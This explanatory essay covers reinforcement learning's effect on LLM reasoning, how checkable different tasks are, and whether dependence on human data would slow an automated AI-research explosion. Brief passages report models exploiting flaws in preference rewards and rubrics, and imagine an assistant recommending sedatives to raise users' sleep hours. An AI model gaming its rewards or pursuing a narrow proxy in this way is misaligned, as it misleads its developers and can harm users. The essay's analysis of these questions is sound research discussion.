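Practice might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhao, the first author of *Absolute Zero*, was one of the researchers.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one could solve only the first, so pass@256 would fall from nearly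 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the originals with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after when allowed 128 attempts.

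Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Programming solutions have to pass a set of tests, which is hard to do by luck. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

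What a model learns in pretraining seems to affect how much it gains from practice. DeepSeek says V3-Base could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. In *Absolute Zero*, the programming version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points lower than the ordinary version in mathematics before practice and 0.7 points higher afterward.

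AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, because its network began with random weights. A language model could also become able to solve new problems by getting more reliable at small steps. A model that gets each step of a 10-step problem right 30% of the time would solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would succeed on 35% of attempts.

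*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks, can teach a model to do things its base model could not. Yue and colleagues wanted to see longer training and more practice in interactive environments. Their results are good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but weaker evidence about loops that keep making new tasks as the model improves.

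If Yue and colleagues are right about those loops too, practice would bring out what a model had already learned from human text and then stop producing gains. Further progress would need new information, which could come from experiments as well as from people. Even so, a model that solves a problem every time is far more useful than one that solves it once in 256 attempts, especially where no program can identify the right answer.

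### Where checks are cheap

Chen and colleagues' survey ranks the signals used in self-improvement, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Systems with stronger signals have improved more. This fits the generation-verification gap, since a model can learn from practice only if something can identify its better attempts.

Much of mathematics and programming is easy to check, but the checks don't cover everything people value. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but not whether another programmer could maintain it.

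Writing is harder to check, and DeepSeek found no reliable automatic reward for it. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of training, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit their flaws. For tasks without a reliable signal, it used human annotation to create examples. Rubrics help in such cases, but a model can learn to exploit them too.

In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't tell whether an argument will persuade a judge. The verdict may take months, and it also depends on the other side's lawyers. Research judgement is even harder to score. A line of research can take years to yield useful results, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have produced.

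In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, AlphaZero's first author, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose a way to extend practice beyond mathematics and code. They argue that imitating people can't take AI systems far beyond what people already know, and that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in its user's sleep and heart rate instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice. People could also report results directly, since someone who has eaten a cake can judge its taste better than a rater who has only read the recipe.

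Training on real-world outcomes would make practice possible in more subjects, but outcomes often take a long time to appear, and someone has to decide which ones matter. For example, an assistant trained only to increase its users' hours of sleep might recommend sedatives to everyone.

AI R&D has more easy checks than law but fewer than mathematics. If a model rewrites training code to run faster, a program can time the new code and confirm that its results haven't changed. Fixing bugs in research software is much like the practice in SSR. A new training method also produces a measurable result, such as how well the trained model predicts unseen text.

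But measuring that result can take a lot of computing. If each attempt at a better method needed a training run of 100 GPU-hours, a GRPO group of 8 attempts would need 800 GPU-hours, and the model would learn nothing if they all failed. DeepSeek faced a milder version of this problem in software engineering, where slow tests limited how much reinforcement learning it could do, and R1 was not much better at such work than DeepSeek's earlier model. Smaller experiments need less computing, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

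A model could also practise part of the skill of choosing research directions by judging which of two past experiments worked better. The developer could get the answers from its own records at almost no cost. However, those records would cover only experiments that someone had thought worth running, so the model would get no practice at recognising good ideas that everyone had passed over.

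## Whether dependence on human data would slow automated AI research

AI systems could do all of a company's research and still have to wait for people to supply data before training each new model. The length of the wait matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while computing hardware stays roughly constant. In a Forethought essay, Tom Davidson argues that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI R&D but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating afterwards.

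### Davidson's case for continued acceleration

Davidson sorts data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more of what it already has, such as coding tasks of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means it has examples of a skill, but at too low a standard, such as students' proofs when it needs a mathematician's. A shortage of coverage means it has no examples of the skill at all. For instance, it might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one.

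Any of these shortages could delay when AI systems match human researchers. Davidson thinks limits on data quantity and quality already reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs. For research skills, coverage may be the bigger problem. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Skills learned on one set of practice tasks also seem to carry over only weakly to others. If that doesn't change, a developer might have to record its researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of a complicated and varied job.

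Davidson focuses on the period after AI-human parity, when a company's AI systems could make about as much research progress alone as its human researchers could. From then on, he doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computing and less data, and researchers can use one dataset for any number of experiments. A shortage of computing for those experiments could still limit progress, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

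Data quality is harder to dismiss as a constraint. Developers currently improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts and turning existing software into practice tasks, all of which draw on skills people already have. Davidson calls the best data they could easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". To go beyond it, AI systems would have to produce better demonstrations than any expert could, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce computing power. He expects this to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but he expects it to be slower than learning from experts.

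Davidson notes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small. He also considers that data may get gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. In that case, past progress already includes some of the slowdown, and AI systems might speed up once they were past the ceiling. But it is unclear why the difficulty would stop growing there.

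Davidson's remaining problem, which he calls the "paradigm tax", concerns what the training data covers. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. They understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist. They might therefore be as good as people at using existing methods but worse than people at using the ones they invented themselves.

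The AI systems would have to write tutorials, exercises and working code that used the new method in many settings, because adding one AI-written paper about it to the next training run wouldn't be enough. PleIAs' encyclopedia project suggests that they could produce enough text. It is less clear that the text would be accurate, since mistakes about a new method would be harder to catch. A company could do this extra work or avoid promising methods that would require it, and either choice would slow progress.

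The slowdown from dependence on human data would disappear once AI systems could learn from as few examples as people do. Davidson expects AI systems to eventually become better than people at learning new methods. Thousands of copies of a model could practise a method at the same time, together gaining years of experience within a month of its invention, which no person could do.

Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which AI systems would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. Data problems might lengthen these stages to six months and one and a half months. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is his judgement and not an estimate from measurements.

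### Research skills that nobody has recorded

Before Davidson's essay appeared, Transformer reported objections to the general idea that data couldn't hold back an explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, expects data to slow an explosion because AI systems need it to learn how to do research. Coordinating dozens of research projects, running a huge computing cluster and choosing promising experiments all take experience. Much of that experience exists only in people's heads, so even a model that can learn from fewer examples may have none to learn from.

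Reed imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing what they are doing and answering an AI system's questions. He suspects that the system would initially need months of recordings, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to train on such data. Delays like these could add several years.

Chipmaking is outside a software intelligence explosion, which by definition doesn't depend on better chips. Software research should be easier to record. AI companies already have their researchers' code, messages and experiment logs, and they can see where their AI systems go wrong on the same work. Davidson also points out that 1,000 people recording themselves for four months would produce over 300 years of experience. But a company may have only a few people who know how to run its largest cluster.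 He accepts that AI systems would learn such jobs more slowly, by following the person who does them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", or step-by-step records of experts at work, in every field it is meant to master. This is a stronger objection to the rapid automation of the whole economy than to the automation of AI research, which is only one field. Davidson replies that AI researchers could invent learning methods that need far less data and work in many fields, as AlphaZero's method worked for different board games. He suggests several routes, including better training from scratch, learning within a long conversation, and synthetic data. He is unsure, though, whether training from scratch will ever need as few examples as people do.

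Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers would be much use at inventing a whole new approach. A reader commenting on the newsletter version of the essay at Forethought argues that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI systems may need to learn about as efficiently as people before any acceleration can start. They would then need the efficient learning method to do the research that was supposed to discover it.

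Davidson answers a similar objection in a footnote. At parity, he says, people would still do the parts of research that have little data, because that is where they have the greatest advantage. AI systems working alone would manage with constant testing and a lot of thinking. This makes parity easier to reach, but a company could then reach it while the pace of its research still depended on a few people.

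Davidson and Reed make different predictions, but Davidson accepts Reed's main point that unrecorded skills could delay the automation of AI R&D. They disagree about whether AI systems that had matched human researchers would still have to wait for human data.

### Longer steps and a minimum wait

Davidson argues that losing human data makes later improvements harder "by roughly the same amount" as earlier ones. In his example, each stage takes 50% longer, so by "amount" he means a percentage. Adding the same number of months to every stage would have a very different effect.

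For example, suppose one large improvement in AI would take 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, halving each time. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Improvement | No delay | 50% longer | 3 months of human data collection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 1.1 | 3.75 |
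| Total for ten | about 24 | about 36 | about 54 |

If every step takes 50% longer, step times still halve and progress still accelerates. But if each step needs three months of human data collection, no step can take less than three months, so progress speeds up only until it levels off near four improvements a year.

Most of the delays Davidson describes would slow research by a percentage. AI systems would do the extra work, such as thinking longer about a demonstration or writing tutorials on a new method, so it would speed up along with everything else. Reed's recordings require work from people, who don't work faster when models improve. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether each new generation of AI needs new work from people.

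A company could shorten the wait by collecting data while other research continued. If it always managed this, each step would take as long as the slower of the two activities, so the times would be 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months. Collecting data would cause no delay in the first three steps. The fact that data hasn't slowed AI research so far is therefore weak evidence that it won't slow research that moves much faster.

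The company could also go without new human data instead of waiting for it. Suppose each step then takes twice as long as it would with no delay, so the steps take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Waiting for the data is faster for the first two steps, makes no difference for the third and is slower for the fourth. From then on, the company would stop buying data and its progress would keep accelerating. The three-month minimum would last only if no amount of extra work by AI systems could replace the human data.

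A general formula applies when people's work takes up a share h of the time and AI systems make everything else s times as fast. If a step now takes one unit of time, the human part still takes h and the rest takes (1 − h)/s. So

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

With h = 10% and s = 100, a step takes 0.109 units, so the speed-up is about 9. Even infinitely fast AI systems could raise it only to 10. With everything else still 100 times as fast, the speed-up would be about 50 if h were 1% and about 3 if h were 30%. These figures are also illustrative, and a researcher would need a developer's project records to measure h.

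The share h counts only the time during which everything else waits, so it can't be calculated from a budget. The invented company from earlier spends 9% of its budget on contractors, but h is zero if their tasks are always ready before the models need them. If only three people in the world can write the tasks, h could be 50%. Hiring more accountants can shorten the wait for accounting tasks, but there may be no other top specialists in attacking AI systems to hire. AI systems could also reduce h by drafting tasks, so that experts only have to check them.

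Davidson's own rough estimate of the speed-up at parity has no such ceiling. He supposes that AI makes ten times as much research labour available and that labour accounts for about half of software progress. If this means that software progress rises with the square root of labour, it would be about three times as fast. He estimates that overall AI progress, which also depends on computing, would be about twice as fast. Under the same square-root rule, 10,000 times as much labour would make software progress 100 times as fast, whereas with h at 10%, the speed-up could never exceed 10. The results differ because, in Davidson's calculation, extra AI labour can keep making up for whatever else is scarce.

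### Data in economic models

Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly one quantity depends on another. If the elasticity of progress to research effort is 0.5, 1% more effort produces about 0.5% more progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing.

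They study a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of algorithmic efficiency on it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

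The actual effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true effect is probably further below the threshold, though they also think the effect has been growing.

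| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | An estimate; others range from 1.5 to 10 times, partly because they cover different stages and sizes of training |
| Growth in research effort | 3 times a year | Estimates of staff and chip growth, with the share of spending on each unknown |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Data on computing and capability, assuming that better algorithms work like more computing |
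| Effect of capability on research effort | About 9% per point | A rough calculation from engineers' reports |
| Effect of data on capability | None given | Unknown |

Cunningham and colleagues include data as an input to capability in the fuller version of the model, but they hold it constant and don't quantify its effect. They found hardly any estimates of how much developers spend on data and suggest using vendors' records. We therefore can't tell from the 15% threshold whether dependence on human data would slow automated research.

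The model helps clarify Davidson's argument. If a data shortage made progress a third slower at every level of capability, the elasticities and the condition for acceleration would stay the same. A shortage that got worse as models improved would reduce the elasticities. For instance, if it halved the effect of better algorithms on capability, from 6.5 to 3.25, each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by 31% instead of 15% to meet the condition for acceleration.

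Davidson suspects that some of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency also comes from better data. If half of that growth depended on new human data and people stopped supplying it, the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.5, which would also raise the threshold to 31%. But one of the higher estimates is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the rough figure of 9%, and progress could already sustain its own acceleration.

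The model therefore doesn't come close to settling the question. In a note for METR, two of its creators, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call their choice of values "very loose". They don't find the evidence for a data bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in software progress. A developer could do this by training models with old algorithms on new data and with new algorithms on old data, then comparing the gains.

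Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial feedback loop, in which better models earn more and the developer spends some of the income on data that improves the next model. They assume that data accumulates in proportion to output. This is reasonable for records of ordinary use, but if very few people have the expertise a developer needs, spending more may only raise their pay.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the whole economy instead of AI research. Each task done by a person or machine produces data that makes machines better at that task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper than people. A machine's productivity is proportional to the amount of useful data raised to a power η between 0 and 1. The simulations set η to 0.2, so doubling the useful data makes a machine about 15% more productive. This value is illustrative, not estimated.

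If the number of machines is fixed and tasks can't easily replace one another, machines eventually do almost everything, but the last stage is very slow. In the long run, the share of tasks done by people is proportional to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η), which is −1/4 when η is 0.2. The share then halves each time the total time elapsed grows 16-fold. If people did 4% of tasks after 10 years, they would still do 2% after 160 years. Machines could do these tasks too, but people would keep them because they were cheaper.

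The result changes if firms can invest in more machines. More machines produce more data, which makes every machine more productive and funds further investment. Output then becomes infinite in a finite time, and automation is complete. No real economy could produce infinite output, but this case shows that the slow final stage depends on a fixed supply of machines as well as on data.

Farboodi and colleagues regard hired experts as a temporary answer to what they call a "cold start" problem. An AI system that can't do a task produces no useful data by attempting it, so people have to supply the first examples. In an extension of the model, a machine needs a minimum amount of data before it can do anything useful. With η at 0.2, a hurdle twice as high requires 32 times as much data. They think enough human labelling, or better learning from recordings, might eventually solve the problem,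 but they don't derive this from the model.

They also discuss a case similar to Davidson's paradigm tax, in which new tasks keep appearing. If the new tasks resemble old ones, machines can use the data they already have. If new tasks appear so quickly that even the most similar earlier tasks are recent, people may have to do the new tasks first and produce the data.

Accelerating AI research would create new techniques at an increasing rate, leaving less time to accumulate data about each one. It would also produce experiment logs faster, so the data shortage wouldn't necessarily get worse. If it did, it would delay each step by a larger percentage than the one before. In the example with steps of 12, 6 and 3 months, if the shortage made the first step take twice as long, the second four times as long and the third eight times as long, each would take 24 months and progress would stop accelerating.
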